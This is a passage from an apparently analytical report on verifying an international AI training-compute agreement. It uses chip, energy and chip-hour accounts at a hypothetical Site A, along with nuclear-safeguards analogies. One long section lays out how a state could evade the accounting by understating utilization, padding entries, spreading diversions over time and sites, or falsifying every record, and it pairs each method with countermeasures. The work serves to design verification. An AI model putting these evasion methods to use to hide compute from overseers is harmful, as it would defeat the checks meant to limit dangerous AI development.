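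At the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in the United Kingdom, a broken pipe leaked about 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed area. The fuel contained 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first warning came from the accounts in March 2005, when the amount of material measured at the plant no longer matched the amount shipped to it. By then the leak had been going on for eight months, and the operator took another month to confirm it.

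The operator, BNFL, had stated in 2001 that the plant's "near real time" accounting was fully operational. After the leak, BNFL said the accounts were designed for overall balances and not for tracking material promptly. THORP is evidence that a balance can reveal a large loss that other systems miss, but also that a monthly detection goal means little if nobody has tested whether the system can meet it. A verifier at Site A could test this by asking the site's operator to leave a known job out of a declaration and timing how long the analysts took to notice.

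### A significant quantity of computing

Inspectors can compare an error in plutonium accounting with the 8 kg needed for a bomb. Nobody has derived the counterpart for AI, which would be the smallest amount of undeclared computing that could produce a model the agreement is supposed to prevent.

One candidate for the significant quantity is the agreement's own limit on training runs. With the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, Site A's smallest reliably detectable diversion would be about 22 significant quantities, not far from Miller's 30 for Rokkasho. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run must be to reach particularly dangerous capabilities. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. The 8 kg figure is also approximate, but it has a basis in physics that 10^24 FLOP lacks.

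*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closest to working out what the figure would depend on. It discusses how many chips a verifier should monitor, but considers a conclusive answer infeasible for now. The figure depends partly on which models the state already has. Training a model from scratch takes the most computing power, adapting a capable model to a dangerous task takes much less, and a state that already has a dangerous model needs only enough to run it. The IAEA deals with a similar problem by setting a larger significant quantity for low-enriched uranium than for highly enriched uranium. An AI agreement might likewise need one figure for training from scratch and a lower one for modifying existing models. The figure for running small models would be too low to verify, since some already run on a laptop.

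Another factor is algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a significant quantity that started at 10^24 FLOP would shrink quickly:

| Years after the agreement | Significant quantity (FLOP) | Site A's smallest detectable diversion, in significant quantities | σ needed to detect one, as a share of chip-hours |
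|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 22 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 65 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 195 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 586 | 0.01% |

A verifier could not triple the accuracy of its measurements every year for long. The hardware cost of a given number of operations also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall almost fourfold a year.

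Progress may not be steady, either. The same 2024 study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. *Mechanisms* adds that AI systems could speed up the search for better algorithms. Lowering the figure by a fixed amount each year could therefore leave it too high after a breakthrough. The MIRI draft would prohibit research into more efficient training to slow this progress. Verifying that ban would require a separate kind of verification, based on interviews and whistleblowers.

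The figure could arguably rise instead. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips train still more capable models. If an agreement is meant only to stop a state from getting ahead of everyone else, the relevant amount of computing is relative to the largest legal runs and could increase as those runs grow. This would not work for an agreement like the MIRI draft, which is meant to keep a fixed level of capability out of everyone's reach.

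Negotiators may be tempted to set the significant quantity at a level their instruments can already detect. Lyman describes the IAEA doing something similar when it could not detect the loss of 8 kg at large plants. It kept the official goal but worked toward a second, looser one based on what measurements at each plant could achieve. It later dropped the second goal. Some saw this as a move to a stricter standard, but Lyman suspects it was a way to avoid embarrassment. The equivalent for Site A would be to declare 2 × 10^25 FLOP significant because the account can detect that much. The balance would then meet its goal, but a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would be as dangerous as before.

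## Finding the cause of a mismatch

When an unexplained difference exceeds the tolerance, the cause may be measurement error, a clerical mistake or a secret training run. The verifier can narrow these down by checking which figures disagree and in which direction.

| Pattern | Innocent causes | Suspicious causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments exceed the register | Chips in transit or unsold, late paperwork | Smuggling, a secret site | Trace missing serial numbers to their last known owner |
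| Energy exceeds what the chips explain | Poor cooling, chips drawing more power than expected, a faulty meter | False idle time, unregistered chips | Compare the rack, cooling and site meters |
| Energy is too low for the declared work | Cold weather, lower power settings, a faulty meter | Work done at a secret site but declared here, a cable that bypasses the meter | Compare the site's meter with the utility's, and check the racks' power use during the declared run |
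| Chip-hours exceed declared work | Low utilization, restarts, unlogged experiments | An undeclared run | Time the declared code on trusted chips |
| Declared work exceeds available chip-hours | Rented chips elsewhere, the wrong number format, a run entered twice | Chips left off the register | Ask where and when each part of the run took place |
| Every layer agrees, but a known model has no declared run | Training before the agreement or abroad | A secret site, a run hidden within the tolerance | Ask for the model's training records |

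In the first pattern, a gap that persists is more suspicious than one that shrinks. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, write that a surge in chip imports far beyond the needs of a region's declared facilities would indicate non-compliance. But the surge may also come from a distributor building up stock or a new data center waiting for its power connection. Those chips should appear on the register within months, while smuggled chips probably won't.

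Economists have used the third pattern to check official statistics. According to Wasil and colleagues, some compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested the growth figures were exaggerated. An AI developer might similarly exaggerate the work done at Site A to explain a model it had trained at a secret site.

The fifth pattern can arise simply because the calculation uses the wrong number format. Suppose Site A declared a training run of 10^26 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^25. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, the run would take 70.2 million chip-hours. Together with the site's other entries, this would exceed the site's available chip-hours by 35.1 million, as if nearly 49,000 chips were missing from the register. But with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast, the run would take only 35.1 million chip-hours and the account would balance.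 Inspectors should therefore check the number format before looking for missing chips. If the 16-bit format is correct, they can ask whether the developer rented chips elsewhere and check the cloud company's bills.

In the last pattern, the accounts may agree only because the run was small. Suppose a company releases a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.2 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization. That is less than Site A's tolerance of 7.6 million, so Site A could have trained the model without triggering an alarm. If the company publishes the model, the verifier can count its parameters but needs training records to establish how many tokens it was trained on and when.

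### Why several layers locate a fault better than one

The equations that connect the layers share some terms but not others. An error in one term therefore disturbs the comparisons that use it and leaves the rest intact. Four different faults at Site A would have these effects:

| Fault | Register and chips on site | Expected and metered energy | Available chip-hours and declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
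| The register lists 5,000 chips that don't exist | 5,000 missing | Agree | 3.6 million unexplained |
| Training reached 45 percent utilization, not 40, and the spare hours went to other work | Agree | Agree | 3.9 million unexplained |
| The power overhead was 1.34, not 1.25 | Agree | 6 GWh too high | Agree |
| 5 million "idle" chip-hours were in use | Agree | 4.4 GWh too high | 5 million unexplained, if the verifier measured idle time itself |

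A verifier with only the chip-hour account could not tell the first two faults apart, because the gaps are almost the same size. A chip count would show which one had occurred. A verifier with only the site's electricity meter would have similar trouble telling bad cooling from false idle time.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) recommends combining verification tools because each one is imperfect. The combined tools can locate a fault only if they rely on different records. If two comparisons take their figure for idle time from the operator's job log, an error in the log will make both wrong.

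The method works best when there is only one fault, because two faults can cancel each other out. The secret run of 5 million chip-hours would add 4.4 GWh to Site A's energy use, but cold weather that lowered the overhead from 1.25 to 1.19 would remove about as much. An operator might also falsify several layers so that they agree with each other.

### A 6 GWh excess at Site A

Suppose Site A's meter records 90 GWh in a month when the declaration implies 84. Inspectors have counted 100,000 chips in the server rooms, which matches the register. The meter's error is about 0.4 GWh, and the usual uncertainty about the overhead adds 3.4 GWh, so together they can't explain the whole 6 GWh excess.

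There are three main possibilities:

- The operator declared 6.9 million chip-hours as idle or failed but used them all. At 40 percent utilization, they would be enough for 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- About 6,700 unregistered chips are running in a room that the inspectors haven't found.
- The cooling system is working poorly and has raised the overhead to 1.34.

The site's total is the same in all three cases, but its parts differ:

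| Energy for the month (GWh) | As declared | False idle time | Extra chips | Poor cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered racks | 67.2 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 16.8 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 22.8 |
| Elsewhere on the site | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Site total | 84.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

If the meters on the registered racks add up to 72.0 GWh, the extra energy went to registered chips. If they add up to 67.2 GWh, the verifier should check the meters on the cooling equipment. A reading close to 22.8 GWh, after allowing for electrical losses, would point to inefficient cooling. A reading close to 18.0 GWh would leave 4.8 GWh unexplained, and inspectors should search for unregistered chips.

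Hourly readings could support the result. The extra chips and their cooling would draw a fairly steady 8.4 MW day and night, while a cooling problem would usually be worst on hot afternoons.

A rack total of 72.0 GWh doesn't prove that the declaration of idle time was false, though. The total would be the same if the chips doing declared work had drawn 1.07 kW each instead of the assumed 1 kW. To tell which happened, the verifier has to check whether the racks declared idle drew only idle power.

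Even if the "idle" chips were working, the operator might say that staff forgot to log some inference. The verifier can test that explanation too, by asking for records of the tokens processed. At 10 percent utilization, the 500-billion-parameter model would process about 2.5 trillion tokens in 6.9 million chip-hours, so the operator should have records of roughly that many. The records are more convincing if the operator gave the verifier their hashes before the alarm.

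The verifier should also check how much of the excess each cause explains, because an innocent cause that explains only part of it is not enough to close the case. If a failing chiller accounts for 2 GWh, the other 4 GWh could still power supposedly idle chips for 4.6 million chip-hours.

### The order of follow-up

Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly serious responses to ambiguous findings. With their focused investigation divided into smaller steps, the order at Site A could be:

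1. Ask the operator for an explanation.
2. Recount the chips and recheck the meters.
3. Check a larger sample of chips and work records.
4. Inspect the suspicious hall or job in depth and interview staff.
5. Demand access to information that is normally confidential.
6. Shut down some or all of the chips during the investigation.

Many cases should end at the first step, for example if the operator can produce a repair record for the chiller. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found permanent commissions helpful for resolving such questions, because experts from both sides already meet there. The operator should have only a few days to respond, since it could otherwise finish a secret run during the discussion.

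The IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's physical inventory, a process it calls "time consuming and costly," as quoted by Baker and colleagues. A complete recount of Site A would also be slow. If checking one chip took a minute, ten inspectors would need about 21 eight-hour days. They would normally check a sample first and recount everything only if the sample revealed a problem. A recount can correct the register, but it can't establish how many chip-hours were used last month, so the verifier would also need extra meters to monitor the next month more closely.

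Denser sampling is practical after an alarm even if it would take too much compute to do every month. The earlier sample of 59 segments was large enough to detect a training record that was 5 percent false. To have the same chance of detection when only 1 percent of the 10,000 segments are false, the verifier would have to rerun 299 segments, which would take about 1.05 million chip-hours, or 3 percent of the compute used in the original run.

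The verifier can also use the pattern of the mismatch to decide whom to interview. Baker and colleagues list the employees likely to know about different violations. If the reported idle time seems false, the verifier would start with the people who manage the computing cluster. If it suspects that the operator has extra chips, construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers may know more. To protect anyone who speaks up, relevant employees could all visit a building that the verifier controls and stay for the same length of time. These investigations burden the operator, which gives it a reason to keep accurate records.

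More intrusive access could expose trade secrets. Tests on confidential models and code would normally give the verifier only a yes or no. A few kilobytes of output could help explain why a test failed, but might also reveal a valuable algorithm. People could also examine the confidential declarations directly. Baker and colleagues would start with the operator's own employees and let the verifier read the code only if that did not resolve the mismatch.

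They reserve a shutdown for extreme cases because of its cost. At the $2 an hour they assume elsewhere for an H100, closing Site A would waste $4.8 million of computing a day. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a shutdown reliable as a last resort, since the operator can cut power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. A shutdown would stop any secret run on Site A's registered chips, but not one at a hidden site.

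Briefly shutting down the registered racks could also help test for extra chips. If the operator left 6,700 hidden chips running, they would still draw about 6.7 MW, plus cooling. If it switched them off at the same time as the racks, the site's power use would fall by more than the registered racks and their cooling could explain.

The operator might refuse to cooperate at any of these steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could then presume a violation, as in nuclear inspections, and that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. But inspections can also fail for other reasons, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out that a missed IAEA inspection goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

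Baker and colleagues suggest that if the evidence remains ambiguous, states could impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. Otherwise, a state could build up a large violation from many small ones that inspectors could never prove. The IAEA leaves penalties to others and mainly refers apparent violations to the UN Security Council.

### Automatic inspections or accusations

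An agreement also has to settle who can order an inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site, usually at another state's request.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has detailed rules for challenge inspections. A state can request an inspection, but every member of the executive council has to agree. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. After approval, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, the site can be under surveillance, and officials can search people and vehicles as they leave. No state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit.

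The IAEA's model agreement, as quoted by the educational website Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), also requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine nuclear inspections and a week for the others. At an AI site, a day may be enough to stop a secret job and delete its files, but moving 6,700 chips in more than 800 servers past the inspectors at the gate would be much harder.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that inspections do not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another. They say states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful ally. Continuous monitoring would be the main form of verification, and inspectors would visit sites to investigate anomalies.

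An automatic rule is harder to block, but it also responds to false alarms. A state with 100 honest sites, monthly accounts and a false alarm rate of 5 percent would have about five false alarms a month. If each led to a challenge inspection, the state would reach its annual limit of 20 in four months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to future work.

One solution would be to let any alarm trigger the less expensive steps, a request for records and a partial recount, but require alarms in two layers for an automatic inspection. If errors in the energy and chip-hour comparisons were independent, both would raise a false alarm in 0.25 percent of balances, or about three times a year across the 100 sites. In practice the errors would be partly related, so the number would be higher. The rule also would not trigger an inspection for violations that disturb only one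 layer, such as a run hidden by understating utilization, so the verifier would still need the power to order one.

States would still need a way to request inspections, because automatic triggers work only where the verifier has data. An intelligence agency might learn of a secret data center that has no meters and appears in no account. Challenge inspections matter less at declared sites, because Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing access to the chips there. Inspectors could then investigate an excess at Site A without waiting for the council.

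### A company's violation or a government's

Suppose the investigation finds that someone used Site A for a forbidden run. Under the draft treaty, a state must prevent everyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding the training limits, so a company's illegal run would also be a failure by its government. Nuclear agreements likewise make the state responsible for its national accounting system, as the IAEA explains in its handbook. But other states would want to know whether the government had ordered the run. A government that the company had deceived could help with the investigation and prosecute those responsible, but one that had ordered the run could not be trusted to investigate.

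Baker and colleagues suggest using a duty to report violations to work out who is responsible. A cloud company can be expected to notice misuse of its chips, and a government misuse on its territory, before an international verifier does. If the cloud company reports a customer, the customer is probably to blame, but if it reports nothing, the company itself may be complicit. The verifier could judge a government in the same way.

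Whether a government reported a company's violation is, on its own, weak evidence of whether the government was involved. An innocent government might fail to report the violation through incompetence, and a guilty one might report the company once it realized that inspectors were about to discover the training run. A report made before any alarm should therefore count for more than one made afterward.

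US export law offers a possible standard for judging claims of ignorance. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, a chip seller is generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knew the reseller planned to divert the chips. But a seller that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the answers. An AI agreement could treat an alarm as a warning sign. A government that learned of the 6 GWh excess and did not investigate would then share responsibility for whatever caused it.

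The verifier can also consider who could have falsified the records. Site A's operator could mislabel idle time in its job log without outside help. If the utility's readings and the customs records were false as well, someone outside the company was probably involved. That would suggest government support, although the company could have bribed officials or hacked the utility. When the state owns the data center, there may be little difference between the company and the government.

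The government's response to the discovery is further evidence of whether it was deceived. The draft treaty requires a state that finds an illegal run to report and stop it, and the run can resume only if the treaty's technical body approves. A government that had been deceived would have little reason to delay, whereas one that had ordered the run might want time to finish it or copy the model elsewhere.

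## How a state could exploit the tolerances

A government that orders a secret training run would want to avoid triggering an investigation. It could keep chips at small hidden sites, leave chips out of the opening inventory, or mislabel the run as inference. At declared sites, it could also exploit the verifier's uncertainty by slightly misstating its figures or by diverting so little computing capacity at a time that the unexplained difference stays within the tolerance.

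### Understated utilization

Suppose Site A's declared training run really achieved 50 percent utilization, while the operator declared 40. The run then took 28.1 million chip-hours instead of 35.1 million, leaving 7 million for a secret run. At 50 percent utilization, that is enough for 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the declared run. In general:

hidden share of the run's chip-hours = 1 − (declared utilization ÷ true utilization)

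If the verifier accepts the 40 percent figure, the account closes with an unexplained difference of zero. The operator still has the full tolerance of 7.6 million chip-hours and could use it to divert more.

The verifier would do better to time the operator's code on the same type of chip than to assume the highest possible efficiency, which would penalize honest operators. If this test established utilization to within 2 percentage points, the operator could safely declare a figure as low as 48 percent, which would hide 1.2 million chip-hours, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a sixth of what it could hide before, but still twice the MIRI draft's limit on training runs.

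An operator might try to mislead the verifier by slowing the site down during measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring at random times, or so often that slowing down beforehand would be impractical. An operator that slowed its chips all the time would gain nothing, because the declared run would then take the declared hours. An operator could also submit slow code for the test and use faster code at the site, but the faster code would probably have a different physical signature.

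### Padded entries

The operator could pad other entries too. These examples use figures from earlier in Site A's account:

| Entry | False claim | Chip-hours hidden (millions) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time | 6.9 million chip-hours idle, when only 1.9 million were | 5.0 | Power meters on the racks declared idle |
| Failures | Restarts took a seventh of the training time, when they took 1 percent | 4.7 | Job logs, saved copies of the model and power readings from each restart |
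| Power overhead | 1.30 instead of 1.25, to explain the energy used by "idle" chips | 3.8 | Separate meters for racks and cooling |
| Unneeded work | A tenth of the declared operations are steps the chips never ran | 3.5 | A search of the code for steps that don't affect the result |

Published figures for restarts vary enough to make a false claim about failures plausible, so the verifier should ask for evidence of each failure. When a run crashes, its power use drops. The job then reloads a saved copy of the model and repeats some of the training, so the repeated part should appear twice in the records.

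An operator can exploit an allowance for wasteful work if its chips skip that work. If the chips do the work, those chip-hours aren't available for anything else. Suppose the verifier estimates operations from power use and allows for repeated calculations at the earlier ratio of 1.33. If Site A has enough memory to avoid the repeats, its operator could use the allowance for 1.7 × 10^25 secret operations. The verifier can limit this by rerunning part of the job with a profiler, a program that counts the operations a job performs, and setting the allowance to match.

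Several small exaggerations can add up to more than the verifier's usual error of 4.6 million chip-hours, because they don't cancel as honest errors do. An operator that exaggerated training, inference and idle time by one standard deviation each would hide 6.9 million chip-hours, which is still below the tolerance. The verifier should therefore check whether the errors in separate entries keep favoring the operator. That pattern isn't proof of cheating, since one wrong assumption about the chips could skew several entries in the same direction.

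### The most favorable explanation for each server

When a server's energy use fits several different jobs, the operator can claim the one that involves the least work, as in Baker and colleagues' example of two servers, described earlier. Their remedy, assigning jobs to servers efficiently, should be little burden to honest operators, who already want to get the most work out of their servers. The differences at a real site would probably be smaller than in the example. Suppose Site A had two halls, one 10 percent faster at training and the other 10 percent faster at inference. The operator could hide 5.9 million chip-hours by declaring that every job ran in the hall that is slower for that kind of job. It might have an honest reason for an inefficient assignment, such as giving users faster answers, but the verifier should ask for evidence.

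The same freedom makes it hard to limit hidden work using power readings from a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues calculated limits for a single A100 chip but not for a facility, where the operator chooses how to spread jobs across chips. Their single-chip limits show how much each additional check or assumption helps:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
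|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 34% |
| Hidden operations use as much energy as those in a real language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was never as low as a cold chip's | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100 percent because hidden work could use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. The fall to 34 percent depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy used per operation. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 100 percent. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use at a site the verifier doesn't trust.

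### Diversion spread over time

A patient state could divert 4.6 million chip-hours a month, one standard deviation of Site A's balance. Each month's account would have only a 26 percent chance of triggering an alarm. Over a year, the diversion would total about 56 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, that is enough for 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the declared training run used.

Whether the yearly total reveals this depends on the type of error. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total grows only by the square root of 12, to 16 million. The diversion then stands out at 3.5 standard deviations. A purely systematic error repeats every month, so the standard deviation also grows to 56 million and the diversion remains at one. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of detection is

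Φ(total diversion ÷ standard deviation of the total − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. For Site A:

| Share of σ² that is systematic | Standard deviation of the yearly total (million chip-hours) | Size of the diversion in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 10% | 23 | 2.4 | 77% |
| 50% | 41 | 1.4 | 39% |
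| All | 56 | 1.0 | 26% |

Even a small systematic error matters a lot. The verifier can reduce it by recalibrating its instruments and repeating its timing tests between periods, so that one month's error doesn't carry over to the next. Recalibration won't help if the method itself is biased.

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar question in the 1980s, when they debated whether taking more inventories at large plants and testing each short balance separately would improve detection. Avenhaus and Jaech found in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* that one balance over the whole period works best when the pattern of the loss is unknown.

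Applied to Site A, with independent errors and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole year, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Test | Detects 4.6 million chip-hours taken every month | Detects 15 million taken in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate monthly tests | 47% | 74% |
| One test of the yearly total | 97% | 24% |

The monthly tests are less likely to catch the slow diversion because each needs a larger tolerance (12.2 million chip-hours) to keep the yearly false alarm rate at 5 percent. They are more likely to catch the sudden diversion because the verifier checks the month it happens in without adding unrelated errors from the other eleven.

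The yearly test also comes too late to stop a loss. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) describes a conflict between detecting a loss with high probability, which favors waiting, and detecting it quickly. The paper studies several compromises that update a cumulative test after every period. None was best in all circumstances, and the paper warns against using all of them at once because the false alarms would get out of control.

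In one of these compromises, Page's test, the verifier adds each month's unexplained difference to a running total and subtracts a small allowance. If the total falls below zero, the verifier resets it to zero, so a few months of low differences can't offset a later diversion. Suppose the allowance at Site A is half a standard deviation (2.3 million chip-hours) and the alarm goes off when the total reaches four standard deviations (18.5 million). If errors are independent, an honest site would have a false alarm about once in 28 years, while the slow diversion would trigger an alarm after about eight months on average. A fixed monthly tolerance with the same false alarm rate would take about 25 months to detect the diversion.

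The operator would still have eight months to divert about 39 million chip-hours, enough for 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cumulative test can prevent a slow diversion from continuing indefinitely, but with errors this large, it can't enforce a low limit on training runs.

The operator could also stop diverting when it expects an alarm. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) studies a version of the problem in which the operator sees each period's balance and can abandon a diversion if the gap looks too large. In that model, diverting less than a critical mass of material is worthless, but an AI developer that stopped early could save a partly trained model and continue months later. The verifier could make it harder to time a stop by disclosing its monthly estimates only if there is an alarm.

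A state can't usefully stretch out a secret run forever, because a later run with better chips and algorithms would eventually overtake it. Parshall estimates that, under an agreement like the MIRI draft, the longest run worth starting would last about two years. The estimate assumes annual growth of 6 percent in chip performance per dollar, 50 percent in algorithmic efficiency and 3 percent in spending. Faster progress would shorten this limit.

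### Diversion spread over sites

A state with ten sites like Site A could divert 4.6 million chip-hours from each in a single month, or 46 million in total, which is enough for 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On average, no site would exceed its tolerance. If the sites' errors are independent, the diversion is 3.2 standard deviations of the combined balance, and a test of that balance has a 94 percent chance of detecting it. If all ten sites have the same error, the diversion is again only one standard deviation, and the chance of detection falls to 26 percent.

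The verifier could make shared errors less likely by using several test clusters. It could also compare the state's sites with similar ones abroad. If the verifier's utilization figure were wrong, every site with the same chips and type of work should show a similar gap. A gap that appears in only one country needs another explanation, which could be innocent, such as less experienced engineers.

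This comparison works only if the verifier believes enough sites in other countries are honest. If several states cheated by a similar amount, the gap would look like a shared error.

### When a state falsifies every layer

In the cases described so far, the operator exploits errors in the verifier's estimates. A state that controls the chip maker, the electricity utility and the data center could make the estimates agree without using any of the tolerance.

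Suppose Site A has 110,000 chips, but the chip maker reports selling it 100,000, the operator registers the same number, and the utility reports 84 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for the month instead of the true 93. The reports are consistent with each other, but the 10,000 undeclared chips could do about 10^25 FLOP a month at 40 percent utilization.

The verifier's own electricity meter would easily detect the 9 GWh difference, since a 0.5 percent error is less than 0.5 GWh. But the state could then admit to using 93 GWh and explain the difference by claiming that Site A's overhead was 1.38 rather than 1.25. The energy equation has four quantities, so the verifier needs independent evidence for three of them to calculate the fourth.

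| Figure | Who might falsify it | Source outside the state's control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip maker, operator | Foreign suppliers' records and the verifier's own count |
| Chip's peak rate | Chip maker | Tests on chips the verifier picks at random |
| Site energy and overhead | Utility, operator | The verifier's meters on the supply, racks and cooling |
| Utilization | Operator | Timing tests on hardware the verifier trusts |
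| Inference served | Operator, domestic customers | Reruns and foreign customers' records |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper on recording the data that enters and leaves AI clusters, separates two requirements. The verifier checks that the operator couldn't have tampered with the evidence, and that the operator's claims are consistent. Existing AI rules don't meet the first requirement. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, without an independent technical way to check them.

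Nuclear inspectors plan for this kind of falsification. Burr and colleagues explain that a country's own accounting system is meant to catch theft and doesn't allow for the plant altering its records, whereas international inspectors have to assume that it might. Bonner and colleagues add that inspectors test the differences between the operator's measurements and their own, both individually and on average. The average can reveal a falsification too small to notice in any single item. If Site A's operator reported power readings that were 1 percent too low, a random error of 5 percent would hide this at any one rack. Averaged over 400 racks, the random error would fall to 0.25 percent, so the 1 percent falsification would be four standard deviations from zero. This assumes the verifier's meters have no systematic error of similar size.

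Foreign suppliers' records become less useful as a state makes more of its own chips. Suppose a state has a million chips, and the verifier can establish domestic production only to within 20 percent. If the state makes a tenth of its chips, about 20,000 are in doubt. If it makes half, the number is 100,000, as many as Site A declares.

A state that makes its own processors may still import memory or manufacturing equipment, and the verifier can use those deliveries to estimate the state's processor output. If the state makes these too, the verifier will need inspectors or instruments inside the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter option, halting production at any factory that can't be tracked. They expect secret factories to become feasible if an agreement has to cover much less capable chips, though these factories would still be easier to find than the small data centers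 they supplied.

The verifier cannot rely much on the counters built into today's chips, because an operator can reach them through firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few countries.

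### When cheating pays

Whether a state would try any of this depends on what it expects to gain and lose. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a branch of game theory that models an inspector and a state that may break the rules if it benefits from doing so. The aim is to find an inspection plan that makes compliance the state's best choice.

The simplest model in Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a compliant state a payoff of zero. A state that cheats gains G if nobody detects it and loses P if the inspector does. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays when

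(1 − p) × G > p × P

The state is therefore better off complying if p is greater than G ÷ (G + P). With Site A's tolerance of 7.6 million chip-hours, this gives:

| Gain compared with penalty | Chance of detection needed | Smallest diversion with that chance (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% | 3.7 |
| Equal | 50% | 7.6 |
| Three times as large | 75% | 10.7 |
| Nineteen times as large | 95% | 15.2 |

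A verifier can deter some diversions that it would probably miss, if the penalty is large enough. The secret run of 5 million chip-hours has a 29 percent chance of being detected, so the penalty would have to be at least 2.4 times the gain to deter it.

This may be too optimistic for AI, because the model assumes that a state gains nothing if inspectors catch it. A state that had already finished training and copied the AI model elsewhere would keep the gain even if it were penalized. Cheating would then be worthwhile whenever G is greater than p × P. To deter the secret run, the penalty would have to be 3.4 times the gain. If the penalty were smaller than the gain, even certain detection would not deter the state. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models a related problem, in which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical time. For a training run, that would mean catching it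 before the AI model was useful.

False alarms also affect the state's choice, because they harm states that comply. If a false alarm does harm F and happens with probability α, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to (G + αF) ÷ (G + P), where G is the gain from cheating and P is the penalty. Suppose G and P are equal and F is a fifth as large. With 5 percent false alarms, the verifier needs a 50.5 percent chance of detecting the secret run but has only 29 percent. With a tighter tolerance that produces 20 percent false alarms, it needs 52 percent and has 59 percent, so cheating no longer benefits the state.

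The verifier also has to stick to its tolerance. Avenhaus shows that if false alarms harm both sides and the inspector can choose whether to inspect, there is no stable outcome in which the state always complies. An inspector who expected compliance would skip the inspection, and the state could then cheat. If the inspector always inspects and credibly announces a high enough false alarm rate in advance, compliance becomes the state's best choice. An AI agreement could likewise publish the tolerance while keeping each month's estimate private.

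Officials have objected to models that assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires comparing it with cheating. Krieger similarly defines IAEA safeguards as effective if complying is the state's best strategy in such a game. The harder problem for AI is that nobody has reliable values for G and P. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model might accept a very high chance of detection.

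### Bargaining over tolerances

States would negotiate the tolerances before any inspections began. Avenhaus and colleagues noted in 1985 that all parties to a nuclear agreement must agree on the length of the balance periods. An AI agreement would also need to settle where the meters go, how many false alarms are acceptable and which work is exempt. A state that planned to cheat would want loose terms, but so might an honest state worried about spying or interruptions to its business.

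A state's most obvious argument for loose terms is secrecy, and negotiators can estimate how much computation each concession could hide. If Site A's operator refused to share its inference records, and the error for that entry rose from 10 to 20 percent, the smallest reliably detectable diversion would grow from 2.2 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the state exempted 5 percent of the site's chips for classified work, those chips could do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP a month unaccounted for.

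Privacy exemptions can have the same effect. Baker and colleagues consider letting customers with small amounts of data vouch for how the operator used it, without giving the verifier any records. They warn that these customers might not notice if the operator served them a somewhat smaller model than it claimed. Suppose the exemption covered a tenth of Site A's inference, or 3 million chip-hours. If the operator used a model half the declared size at the same utilization, it could hide 1.5 million chip-hours.

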